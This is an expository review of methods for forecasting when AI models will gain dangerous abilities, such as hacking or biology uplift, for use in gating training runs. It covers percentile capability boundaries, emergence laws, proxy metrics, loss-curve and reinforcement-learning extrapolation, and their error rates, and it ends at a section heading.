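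The researchers had also estimated when models would match the experts on RE-Bench. Their central date was December 2026, about a year too late, with a 95% confidence interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The interval contained the actual date, but at nearly eight years it is too wide to help anyone decide whether to start a training run.

The two underestimates were on hacking and AI research, areas where OpenAI sets danger thresholds. Three tests are too few to show a general bias, and the errors went in both directions, so adding the same amount to every forecast would not have fixed them. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for models that use much more computing power to reason before they answer.

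A company also cannot use a forecast based on the date to decide how to change a particular run, because the formula does not include the run's size or training data. Such a forecast is better suited to planning several years ahead, for instance for security against foreign states, but the method has no track record for such planning.

### An upper boundary instead of an average

To gate a model, a company needs to forecast how capable it could become in skilled hands, rather than the average score of similar models, which roughly half of them will exceed. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated this upper limit from about 7,000 model checkpoints and six tests. They tested about 2,000 of the checkpoints themselves and took the other scores from public leaderboards.

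For each amount of pretraining computing power, they estimated the 98th percentile of scores after post-training, which is the level that only 2% of models exceed. The curve again has an S-shape:

q(C) = y₀ + L · σ(a + b · log₁₀C)

Here y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and b cannot be negative, so the boundary never falls as computing power grows. In the fitting method, a model that scores 10 points above the curve adds 9.8 to the penalty, while one 10 points below adds only 0.2, so the total penalty is smallest when about 2% of the models lie above the curve.

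The single best score at each level is an unreliable measure because it tends to rise simply as more people try, and one misleading result can determine it. For example, a model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on a set of hard math problems, while the next best model on the same base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause, but such a result can mean that the test questions leaked into the training data.

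The 98th percentile also fits the cost-loss rule when a miss is 50 times as bad as a delay. The rule's threshold is then 2%, and the risk exceeds it exactly when the 98th-percentile boundary, at the planned computing power, is above the red line. In general, the right percentile is 1 − C/L, where C is the cost of the delay and L is the loss it prevents. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a delay, the company needs the 99.9th percentile. Only about seven of 7,000 models would lie above that curve, so a few contaminated scores could move it a long way.

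This reasoning treats the new model as a random draw from the models in the data, which a leading company's model is not. Most of the data comes from open-weight models, many of them small. More than 600 of the leaderboard entries were versions of Llama 3 8B. A company with better staff and a bigger post-training budget would have more than a 2% chance of beating the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundary held over time by fitting it to models from one period, usually three months, and comparing it with models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. Even a 2-point error can double the risk of a miss, because it can mean that 4% of models exceed the boundary instead of 2%. They compared the periods only where their ranges of computing power overlapped, so they did not test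 whether the boundary holds for a run larger than any before it, where a gate is often most needed.

The boundary may also be too low because each score in the data comes from a single model, whereas users can try several and keep the best answer. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) compared 21 models on 16 tests and found that standard scores can greatly understate what people could get by combining models and sampling repeatedly. Its estimates depend on choosing well among the models and answers, and practical ways of doing that still need work. On SWE-Bench Verified, the possible gain is about six percentage points, since the best single model reached 80.9% in 2025 and all the models that Epoch AI had run, taken together, solved 87% of the problems.

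### When the training recipe changes

The boundary on the hard math problems shifted over time, with more new models than expected scoring above the one from the previous period. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a version that used model size and date, and estimated the 98th-percentile score for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest dates in their data, it rose from 3% to 94% on the hard math problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Forecasters who relied on the early math scores would have greatly underestimated later ones, even for models of the same size.

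Post-training seems to explain much of the difference. Models that had only been through pretraining scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on math, so better post-training had much more room to raise math scores. A dangerous ability could resemble either test. Advice on biology depends heavily on knowledge, which may make it more like MMLU-Pro. Hacking is probably closer to math, because a computer can check whether an attack worked and reinforcement learning can reward success.

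Statistical fits describe the training methods developers used in the past. Almost all the models behind Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts dated from before companies began training models to reason at length, a method OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in 2024. The older scores could not have shown how much the new method would add. Scores on some tasks follow no stable curve even when training methods stay the same.

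More elaborate statistics help only partly. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a separate adjustment for each model family and accounts for the links between test scores. This should improve predictions for families already in the data. But for a family with a new recipe, forecasters would have to guess the adjustment until someone tested its models.

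According to Zhang and colleagues, if a new recipe raised the boundary, too many of the next period's models would score above the old curve, and researchers would then fit a new one. They would not need to test every model, since a well-chosen subset that cost a fifth as much to test gave almost the same curve. A correction a few months later is good enough for a public leaderboard but too late for a gate, which will already have let through the models that reveal the error. The company that invents the recipe is also the most exposed to this error, since its own model may be the first to beat the curve.

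## Fine-tuning small models to predict abilities that have not yet appeared

Curve fitting works only when some scores have begun to rise. While every model still scores at chance, the curve is flat and can't be used to predict when the ability will appear. Advance warning would be most valuable then, before any model has the ability.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used models that all fail at a task to predict how capable a model must be to succeed. They fine-tuned the models on the task. Models that had scored at chance with a few solved examples in the prompt could score well above chance after training on thousands. Fine-tuning moved the point of emergence, where scores rise above chance, towards weaker models, and more training examples moved it further. The researchers measured how this point shifted as they used fewer examples,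 then extended the trend down to the handful that a prompt contains.

### Two formulas

The first formula relates a model's score to its pretraining loss:

performance = A · max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the pretraining loss in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. At a loss of 2 nats, a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of about 14%. B is the score a model would get by guessing. E is the emergence point, the loss at which scores start to rise, and A is how steeply they rise as the loss falls further. With E = 1.8, B = 25% and A = 100 percentage points per nat, a model with a loss of 2.0 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.7 scores 35%.

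Snell and colleagues used loss rather than computing power because models of different sizes had similar scores at the same loss, both before and after fine-tuning. They chose this simple shape, a flat line and then a slope, to locate the bend. The shape isn't meant to forecast how fast scores rise after the bend, so a company would still have to guess how far beyond it the red line lies.

The second formula, which the researchers call an emergence law, describes how the bend moves:

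E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are constants that the researchers estimate from the data. For example, if k = 0.005, α = 2 and C = 1.84, models rise above chance once their loss falls below 2.26 with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, or below 2.08 with 1,000. For a prompt with five examples, D = 5 and the emergence point is a loss of 1.85.

Nobody can observe E directly, so the researchers substituted the second formula for E in the first and fitted all the constants at once to the raw test scores. They gave more weight to the smallest fine-tuning sets, which are closest to the prompt.

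### One prediction, step by step

For their main tests, Snell and colleagues used OpenLLaMA, a series of open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its developers had published checkpoints from throughout training. On MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, every 3B checkpoint scored at chance, while the two larger models rose above chance before their training ended. The researchers could therefore make a prediction from the 3B model alone and check it against the larger models.

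They took six checkpoints of the 3B model, from early in training to the end. They fine-tuned each one on a full set of MMLU questions, and on two random samples at each of six smaller sizes, down to one-sixteenth of the set. This gave 13 fine-tuned versions of each checkpoint, or 78 in all, which they tested on separate questions. They fitted the formulas to the results and set D to 5, because the standard MMLU prompt has five examples. The predicted emergence point was a loss of 1.855. The larger models' scores showed that emergence came slightly later, at 1.814.

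### Results on five tasks

The researchers repeated this for GSM8K (school math problems), CommonsenseQA (questions about everyday life) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). To find out how early they could have made each prediction, they removed the latest checkpoints one by one and refitted the law. The last column gives the longest successful lead, which is the computing power used to train the first model to show the ability divided by the computing power used to train the most heavily trained model in the fit.

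| Task | Predicted emergence (loss) | True emergence (loss) | Longest lead in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.9 times |

All four predictions met the researchers' standard for success, an error of no more than 0.1 nats. That standard is looser than it sounds because, by their figures, the 13B and 34B versions of Llama 2 also differ in loss by 0.1 nats, and the larger one took about 2.6 times as much computing power to train on the same amount of text. An error of that size would cancel most of a fourfold lead. The errors in the table are smaller than this, but on MMLU the error grew from 0.041 to 0.076 nats at the longest lead.

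The uncertainty estimates were less successful. Snell and colleagues gave a 90% range for each emergence point, but the true value fell inside it on only two of the four tasks. On CoLA, the ability appeared in weaker models than the range allowed, which is the dangerous direction for an error. Four tasks are too few to measure calibration, but a gate that acts on a 2% risk needs the edges of such ranges to be accurate.

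The method also needs a lot of data. The researchers refitted the law 71 times with some of the checkpoints or fine-tuning sets left out, and more than a third of the predictions missed by over 0.1 nats. Some of these fits had very little data, but on CommonsenseQA, leaving out just the last checkpoint raised the error from 0.003 to 0.985 nats, and the true value was far outside the 90% range. A forecaster facing a new ability would see a confident prediction with no sign that it was wrong.

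The researchers also tested the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on APPS, a harder set of programming problems. Even the largest model solved only 0.16% of them. Fine-tuning again shifted the emergence point. The law predicted emergence at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% range of roughly 250 to 500 billion, while a second way of estimating the uncertainty gave 225 to 830 billion. Nobody could check the prediction because Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size.

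### What a fourfold lead means in months

The computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, the 4.3-fold lead on MMLU equals about 11 months and the 1.9-fold lead on CommonsenseQA about 5. Growth at a single company may be slower. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, put annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. If training runs grew at those rates, a fourfold lead would last 12 to 15 months, although the spending covers much more than one run.

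These conversions assume steady growth, but companies increase computing power in jumps. If the next run uses ten times the computing power of the last, a fourfold lead from the older model is too short to cover the whole run. The company could instead fine-tune checkpoints from the new run. If the ability would appear at the end of a nine-month run at constant speed, a 4.3-fold lead would allow a forecast after about two months, seven months before the ability appears. A 1.9-fold lead would leave a little over four months, minus the time for dozens of fine-tuning runs.

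Either way, the warning is long enough to prepare misuse safeguards, and perhaps to run a human trial, but much too short to build security against a foreign state. Snell and colleagues thought that high-stakes decisions might need much longer leads, closer to the thousandfold lead that OpenAI achieved on tasks where scores were already rising.

The models in the fit are also "small" only relative to the model they are meant to predict. To forecast an ability that will appear in a billion-dollar run, a company would need a model or checkpoint already trained with about a quarter of that run's computing power.

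### When the training data changes

An ability's emergence point depends on the training data. Snell and colleagues also tested a second version of OpenLLaMA, which differed from the first mainly in its training data, and its MMLU scores rose earlier. The law correctly predicted which version would be first, but only because the researchers had fine-tuned checkpoints of both, so a company that changes its data with each generation of models can't reuse the old emergence point.

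Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *Small-Scale Experiments*. They asked whether very small models could reveal the scaling law for pretraining loss, which an emergence law needs to turn a loss into a model size or a date. They fitted the law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on one with 268 million. They could see no reliable pattern when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, at each size, but they got an accurate law when they tried 256.

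But small errors grew as Lourie and colleagues extended the law further. Separate fits, each based on 128 runs, agreed near the data but diverged widely beyond it. They accept that loss is a good guide to ability as long as the training data stays the same, but conclude that once the data changes, small experiments have "limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes". They still recommend such experiments for comparing model designs, which is easier than forecasting a dangerous ability.

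*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that a model's random starting weights also affect when abilities appear during training. Snell and colleagues fitted each of their main predictions to checkpoints from a single run, so their ranges don't account for this variation.

In very small models, it may be possible to predict when an ability will appear in each training run. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 models that differed only in their random start, and tracked an internal component that has to form before a model can continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The component appeared before the ability, by about 15% of the training run, and its timing predicted almost perfectly which models would gain the ability first. This method works only for abilities with a known internal precursor, and nobody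 has identified one for designing a pathogen or breaking into a network.

### Proxy metrics

Another approach is to find a measurement that improves while the test score is still at chance. A model that can't solve a problem may still be able to follow an expert's solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) ran expert solutions through each model and recorded its predictions at every step. One of their 80 metrics is how often the model's top five guesses include the expert's next word or symbol. The "experts" in their experiments were stronger AI models, but human solutions would also work.

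The researchers first ranked 18 models on hard reasoning tests. They chose and weighted the metrics using four tests, then predicted the ranking on two others. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Ordinary loss on web text had an average correlation of 0.36.

The metrics also worked on tiny models. Using models as small as 4 million parameters, Patel and colleagues correctly predicted which of two training datasets would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model more than 85% of the time. This took about 1/100,000 of the larger model's computing power. An earlier method, from *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025), did worse at almost every compute budget.

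The most relevant experiment for a gate is one in which the researchers forecast actual scores. They used the first 80,000 training steps of one 7B model to predict its accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast based on loss and 5.5 for one based on computing power.

This reach is much longer than the fourfold lead of emergence laws, but the task was easier. Patel and colleagues converted a proxy metric into a test score by fitting a curve to the scores of the early checkpoints. If those scores were all at chance, there would again be no curve to extend. Patel and colleagues did not forecast accuracy on the hard reasoning tests or try any agent tasks. A company could use a proxy metric to see that a model was getting closer to an ability, and an emergence law to estimate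 when the ability would appear, but nobody seems to have combined the two.

### Agents and reinforcement learning

Snell and colleagues doubted that their method would work as well for agents, because fine-tuning on one task may not help a model combine many skills. Later researchers have made progress on part of this problem. In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) studied ten base models, meaning models that have not gone through post-training. Base models almost never complete a software task from start to finish, often because they can't use the tools correctly.

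The researchers therefore replayed successful attempts by stronger agents and found the decisive step, the first change to the code that made the tests pass. They gave each base model everything up to that point and let it try to finish the task up to 16 times. The success rates ranked the ten models in almost the same order as their SWE-Bench Verified scores after post-training (rank correlation 0.99). The correlation for HumanEval, a popular test of writing short programs, was −0.39.

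A company that knows which of ten models will make the best agent still does not know when any of them will cross a red line. But the result suggests that models scoring zero on an agent test can differ greatly in ability. Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, found even more hidden ability with better elicitation. They gave base models a simpler text format and the opening steps of another model's attempt, after checking that those steps did not reveal the solution. With this help, Qwen3.5-35B solved 34% of SWE-Bench Verified problems on a single try, without any fine-tuning.

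The same researchers tracked their own model through five stages of pretraining. Its success rate rose from 10% to 27% in the third stage, when its developers added records of agents at work and trained it on longer texts. An emergence law fitted to the first two stages could not have accounted for these changes.

Reinforcement learning raises a similar difficulty, though in some settings its results are fairly predictable. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They found that pretraining loss predicted well how many puzzles a model would solve after a given amount of reinforcement learning. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning could bring out correct moves that the model had almost never made before. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that models that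 succeed more often within a fixed number of tries before reinforcement learning also do so afterwards.

Success before training may still be too rare to detect, in which case small training choices greatly affect the outcome. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models the separate steps of an artificial task. Some did every step reliably but never produced a complete solution, so reinforcement learning had nothing to reward and they did not improve. After modest training on combined steps, reinforcement learning produced large gains. A forecaster who tested only the separate steps would have missed this difference.

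### Testing the method on a dangerous ability

Fitting an emergence law requires at least a few hundred solved examples and a reliable way to score answers. Hacking may be the easiest area to start with, because many problems from past competitions have published solutions and answers can be scored automatically. AI research is harder, since RE-Bench, for example, has only seven problems.

In biology, the ideal training set would be hundreds of working instructions for making and spreading dangerous agents, which nobody should assemble. Researchers could instead use questions about hazardous knowledge, or harmless laboratory procedures of similar difficulty, but they would then be forecasting performance on the substitute. The best-known set of such questions is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which covers biology, chemistry and hacking. *Artificial intelligence and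 biosecurity* (2026) warns that WMDP scores are only a proxy for real hazardous ability.

The experiment could also create the danger it is meant to predict, because a fine-tuned model gains the ability earlier than an ordinary one. The company would have to protect both the training set and the fine-tuned weights as if the model had already crossed the red line. Only a restricted team inside the company, or a government body such as AISI with secure access to the weights, could therefore do the work. Access through a chat service would not be enough, because Snell and colleagues found that changing the prompt did not move the emergence point.

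Very small changes to the weights did move it, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can make such changes. A decision to publish weights should therefore depend mainly on what the model can do after an attacker fine-tunes it. The company can measure this directly by fine-tuning the model on as many examples as an attacker could plausibly collect, without extrapolating to prompted performance. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends such testing before release.

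As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of an emergence law on a dangerous-capability benchmark. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a related method that would estimate a new model's harmful uplift from its ordinary test scores and the results of earlier human trials, but presents it only as a first step for others to develop. A backtest of emergence laws would take fairly few resources, because WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, much like MMLU, and the OpenLLaMA checkpoints are public. Researchers could repeat the original experiment on hazardous knowledge, using weak, older models as the test cases.

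## Predicting a finished model from the early part of its training run

An emergence law uses checkpoints to estimate when a missing ability will appear. Developers can also use the early part of a run to predict, more broadly, how good the model will be when training ends. This forecast is only available once training has started, but it is based on the actual model, including its data and random starting weights.

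### What a developer can see partway through

During pretraining, the developer has a loss curve with thousands of points, a series of saved checkpoints and a written plan for the rest of the run. The time left to act on this information depends on the length of the run.

| Share of run completed | Time left in a three-month run | Time left in a nine-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 weeks | 35 weeks |
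| 30% | 9 weeks | 27 weeks |
| 70% | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |

At 10% of the training run, the checkpoints probably still fail most hard tasks, so the forecast relies mainly on the loss. By 30%, the loss curve usually has a clear trend. At 70%, testers have a model whose loss may be close to its final value, but the plan for the remaining steps can still change the finished model a lot.

The most important part of that plan is the *learning rate*, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. Developers raise it during a short warm-up, then lower it, either gradually or mostly near the end.

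### Extending the loss curve

The simplest method fits the kind of scaling law introduced earlier, a power law with a floor E, but replaces computing power with D, the amount of text used so far: L = E + B·D^(−β). Suppose a run will use 16 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and the loss is 2.30 after 1 trillion, 2.20 after 2 trillion and 2.12 after 4 trillion. The first doubling lowered the loss by 0.10 and the second by 0.08, or 80% as much. Under a power law, that ratio stays the same, so the two remaining doublings should lower the loss by 0.064 and 0.051, to about 2.005. Subtracting the reductions from all further doublings gives a floor of 1.80, and the full formula, with D in trillions, is L = 1.80 + 0.50·D^(−0.32).

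This kind of calculation magnifies small measurement errors. If the second measurement had been 2.205, the floor would be 1.40 and the predicted final loss 1.98. Real fits use many more points, which reduces the effect of noise.

The learning rate causes another problem, which more data does not fix. While the rate is high, the weights keep overshooting and the loss stays higher than it needs to be. When the developer lowers the rate, the weights settle and the loss falls faster than before. Extending the earlier curve therefore predicts a weaker model than the developer will get, which is dangerous for a gate because a model could pass when it should have been stopped.

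Luo, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules*. When they cut the learning rate by 70% in one experiment, the loss eventually fell about 0.09 below that of an equivalent run at the higher rate. By a rough comparison with the Llama 2 models in the previous section, a forecast that ignored the cut would be off by about as much as one that overlooked a doubling of the run's computing power.

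Their formula includes the schedule explicitly:

L(t) = L₀ + A·S(t)^(−α) − LD(t)

The first two terms are a power law with a floor, except that S(t), the sum of all the learning rates up to step t, replaces the amount of text. LD(t) is the extra fall in loss from lowering the learning rate. Each cut contributes an amount proportional to its size, and the benefit builds up over the following steps. Luo and colleagues fitted the constants to three runs of at most 24,000 steps, then predicted the loss curves for other schedules, including some of 72,000 steps. For a model with 400 million parameters, the average error was 0.005. An earlier formula in *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (Tissue and Wang, 2024) takes a similar approach and needs only one or two training curves.

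Another method uses the shape of the whole loss curve. According to *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), the loss curves of small and large models can follow the same path once rescaled, provided that the training settings match. A developer can learn this path from small runs, then estimate a large run's final loss by finding the value that makes its partial curve fit the path. When the settings differ, the curves can cross, so the run with the lower loss halfway through may finish with the higher one.

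A developer can also copy a checkpoint and improve the copy by training it briefly while quickly lowering the learning rate. Shen and colleagues did this at 14 points in a run of 200 billion tokens, using 5 billion tokens (2.5% of the full run) each time. Safety testers would do better to examine such a copy than the raw checkpoint, because anyone who stole the weights could make the same improvement with little compute. Lourie and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate at the end of each small run also improved their scaling law, cutting the squared error of its predictions by 98%.

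### How accurate loss forecasts have been

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) collected the training records of 485 published models and fitted more than 1,000 scaling laws to them. Fits that used intermediate checkpoints were much more accurate than fits that used only finished models, even without accounting for the learning-rate schedule. Discarding data from the first 10 billion tokens of training also helped, reducing errors for two model families from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. A developer could usually estimate a model's final loss from about the first third of its training run.

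The best typical error was about 4%, or 0.08 nats at a loss of 2.0, which is comparable to the effect of doubling computing power. Choshen and colleagues thought no one should expect much better, because models that differ only in their random starting weights can differ in loss by up to about 4%. That limit matters more before training than during it, since a partial run already reflects its own random start. Luo and colleagues got much smaller errors in controlled experiments on similar models, which more closely resemble the situation of a company with good records of its own runs.

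Sparsely recorded training runs are harder to predict than runs with smooth loss curves. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 682 real training runs and gave forecasters the first 20% of each. It scored each method by how much it reduced the error compared with assuming the curve would stay at its last value. On smooth loss curves, the best curve-fitting method cut the error by 62%, and the best language model, which also read the run's settings and code, cut it by 66%. Records of related runs lowered the error by a further 39%. But on sparsely recorded runs by volunteers, every method lost most of its advantage, and none could reliably predict which runs would fail.

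### The GPT-4 predictions

OpenAI made the best-known forecasts of this kind for GPT-4, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the run started, and without using any of its partial results, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on an internal codebase that was not in the training data. The prediction came from a power law with a floor, fitted to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it was very accurate.

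OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. This time it used models with up to a thousandth of the computing power, and this formula:

−average of log(pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

C is the computing power, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a given problem. Averaging the logarithms of pass rates shows progress on problems a model still usually fails, because a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.

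OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems from the forecast. It used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once, explaining that very low pass rates are difficult or impossible to estimate. It sorted these problems into six groups by difficulty, and most of the predictions were close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method therefore worked for an ability that small models already had to some degree, but the excluded problems are more relevant to deciding whether to train or release a model.

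### From loss to ability

A company that has predicted a model's final loss still has to work out what the model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues rely on other researchers' finding that models pretrained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, whatever their size, design or training settings. If so, the company could instead test an older model that reached the predicted loss after pretraining on the same data.

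There is usually no such model for a frontier run, because the run is meant to reach a lower loss than any before it. The company then has to extrapolate both the loss curve and the relationship between loss and ability. If a score rises by 100 percentage points for each nat the loss falls, as in the previous section's example, an error of 0.08 nats in the predicted loss adds an error of 8 points to the predicted score.

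The condition about data also fails within a single run, because developers often change the mix of text in the later stages. Qin and colleagues, for example, added records of agents at work. A forecast from the first 30% of that run could have been right about the loss on ordinary text but wrong about software skills. Even with fixed data, results on many individual tests are unpredictable. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier research which found that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale.

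### How much post-training adds

In 2023, a forecaster predicting scores on academic tests could almost ignore post-training. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a collection of exams before its training with human feedback and 74.0% after. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers has since made the gains from post-training larger and much more uneven.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 200 steps of reinforcement learning on 48,000 math problems. Qwen3-14B-Base had only been pretrained, while Gemma-3-12B-IT had already had some post-training. The scores are percentages.

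| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

Outside math, the two models' scores moved in opposite directions on all three tests. Qwen's scores also depended on the training method. With 5,000 coding problems added to the training set, it reached 46.2% on AIME and 30.2% on CodeContests. Training it instead to imitate worked math solutions from a larger model produced 63.0% on AIME but only 11.9% on CodeContests. The same pretrained model, with the same pretraining loss, could thus end up at 33%, 46% or 63% on AIME.

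Better software adds to the uncertainty, as it did for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-Bench Verified.

### Predicting reinforcement learning

Once reinforcement learning starts, developers can fit a curve to it as they do for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used an S-curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of compute needed to reach half of the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. In their largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and then continued the run to 100,000. The S-curve gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the score leveled off near 65%. An ordinary power law fitted to the same half of the run gave a ceiling of 100%. Across three repeated runs of a smaller experiment, the estimated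 ceilings varied by at most 1.5 points.

These results are impressive, but the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the method needs a stable training recipe. The researchers' starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours. They also raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% by doing one calculation at higher numerical precision, so making that change halfway through a run would invalidate the forecast.

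Cheng and colleagues tested forecasts on other kinds of tasks by fitting curves to the first 200 steps of two runs, then training to step 350, which almost doubled the computing power. An S-curve and a straight line against the logarithm of computing power fitted the early results about equally well, but their predictions diverged later. The line was closer for the run with only math problems, while the S-curve was generally closer for the run that included coding. Forecasts of math scores held up well, but those for coding and planning were less reliable. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, the estimated ceiling for one run was 48.5% when the researchers measured computing power in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps. A company with a limit of 45% would therefore forecast that the run could exceed it under the first measure but not under the second.

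The ceiling is hard to estimate because most runs stop before the curve starts to flatten. Shen and colleagues had this problem with their chess models and fitted a straight line instead. The slope increased with the amount of pretraining text, both for the chess models and for a math model with 1 billion parameters. A company's next model will probably have had more pretraining than its last, so a company that expects the same gain from reinforcement learning may underestimate it.

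*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports successful predictions on math, both from the early steps of a run and from smaller models to one with 72 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues got weaker results on more varied runs. Given the first 20% of a reinforcement-learning run, the best language model's forecasts had 43% less error than repeating the last value, while the best curve-fitting method in their main comparison had only 13% less. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which tested agents in the game Craftax rather than language models, argues that no scaling law will hold for every training environment. Results on hacking exercises and long software projects could be quite different from those on math problems, and Khatri and colleagues left training on agent tasks to future work.

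### What a gate during training could do

A loss forecast made 10% to 30% of the way through a nine-month training run would give a company 27 to 35 weeks' notice, just enough for a six-month human trial. In a three-month run, the company would have only 9 to 12 weeks, so it would have to start the trial before training began. In either case, it could begin tightening access to the weights immediately.

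Developers could also use the forecast to choose which checkpoints get deeper tests. The most informative test would take a copy of the checkpoint, lower the learning rate, fine-tune it a little and give it many attempts at each task. Before reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model solved 16% of the AIME 2024 problems on a single try but 90% within 1,024 tries. Many attempts can therefore reveal abilities that post-training might later make more reliable, but they do not set an upper limit on what the model can do after post-training. On a planning task called BoxNet, the share of problems the model solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% before reinforcement learning on math and code to 67% afterwards.

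If the company stopped the run late, it would lose little, but the model would be nearly as capable as if the run had finished. In the worked example above, a model stopped at 70% and given the same final lowering of the learning rate would have a loss of about 2.03, compared with 2.005 for the full run. Slowing the run would mainly give the company more time before it finished. Using half as many chips for the last 30% of a nine-month run would lengthen that part from 12 weeks to about 24.

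A better point to stop training is between pretraining and reinforcement learning, when much of the dangerous ability may still be missing. OpenAI's hold on its largest planned reinforcement-learning run in August 2026 came at this stage. Once such a run is under way, a forecast gives less warning. If a run like Khatri and colleagues' largest used 80 GPUs, a forecast made at the midpoint would come about 26 days before the run ended.

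A false alarm from any of these forecasts might add a few weeks of testing, which a company could accept fairly often. Using a forecast to clear a model is much harder to justify. The choice of post-training alone can move a score by 30 points, so a company with a 2% limit on the risk of a crossing cannot rely on a forecast. It would still have to test the model after post-training, with the best tools available, before allowing wide internal use.

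## Why dangerous abilities are harder to forecast than average test scores

The most accurate forecasts so far have been of pretraining loss and of scores averaged over many questions. A gate depends on a narrower ability, such as whether a model can help a novice make a virus, which is harder to predict because performance on a single task often doesn't follow the average and a harmful act takes many steps. A widely used model also has far more chances to do something dangerous than testers can give it, and even a good test measures only a proxy for harm.

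### What an average hides

Averaging makes forecasting easier because errors on different tasks partly cancel. If a forecaster's errors on 46 tasks were independent and typically 10 points each, the error in the average would be about 1.5 points. In 2024, Gadre and colleagues reported that scores on individual tasks could be hard to predict, but the average over dozens of tasks followed a clearer trend.

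Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked whether scores on each of the 46 tasks in that study followed a simple curve, y = a·e^(cx) + b, where x is the model's loss on a separate set of text. Scores on only 18 tasks (39%) did. On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

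Small changes in method also altered the curves. To compare models trained on different data, researchers have to measure loss on a common set of text, and there is no obvious choice. On a conversational question-answering test, one training dataset looked better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on code. One team got a clean curve on CommonsenseQA, the test on which Snell and colleagues' emergence law had proved fragile, while scores went up and down in another team's experiments, which offered fewer answer options and differed in other details.

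Some of the irregularity comes from limited data. A reading test called BoolQ showed no trend in one set of models because their losses were too similar, but a trend appeared in a set with a wider range of losses. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may make more tasks predictable. Their 39% figure describes ordinary language tests, so it is not an estimate for hacking or virology. Still, a company can't assume that a dangerous ability will follow a smooth curve just because the average does. It has to check that ability separately, with its own models and its own test.

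### How scoring weakens the link with computing power

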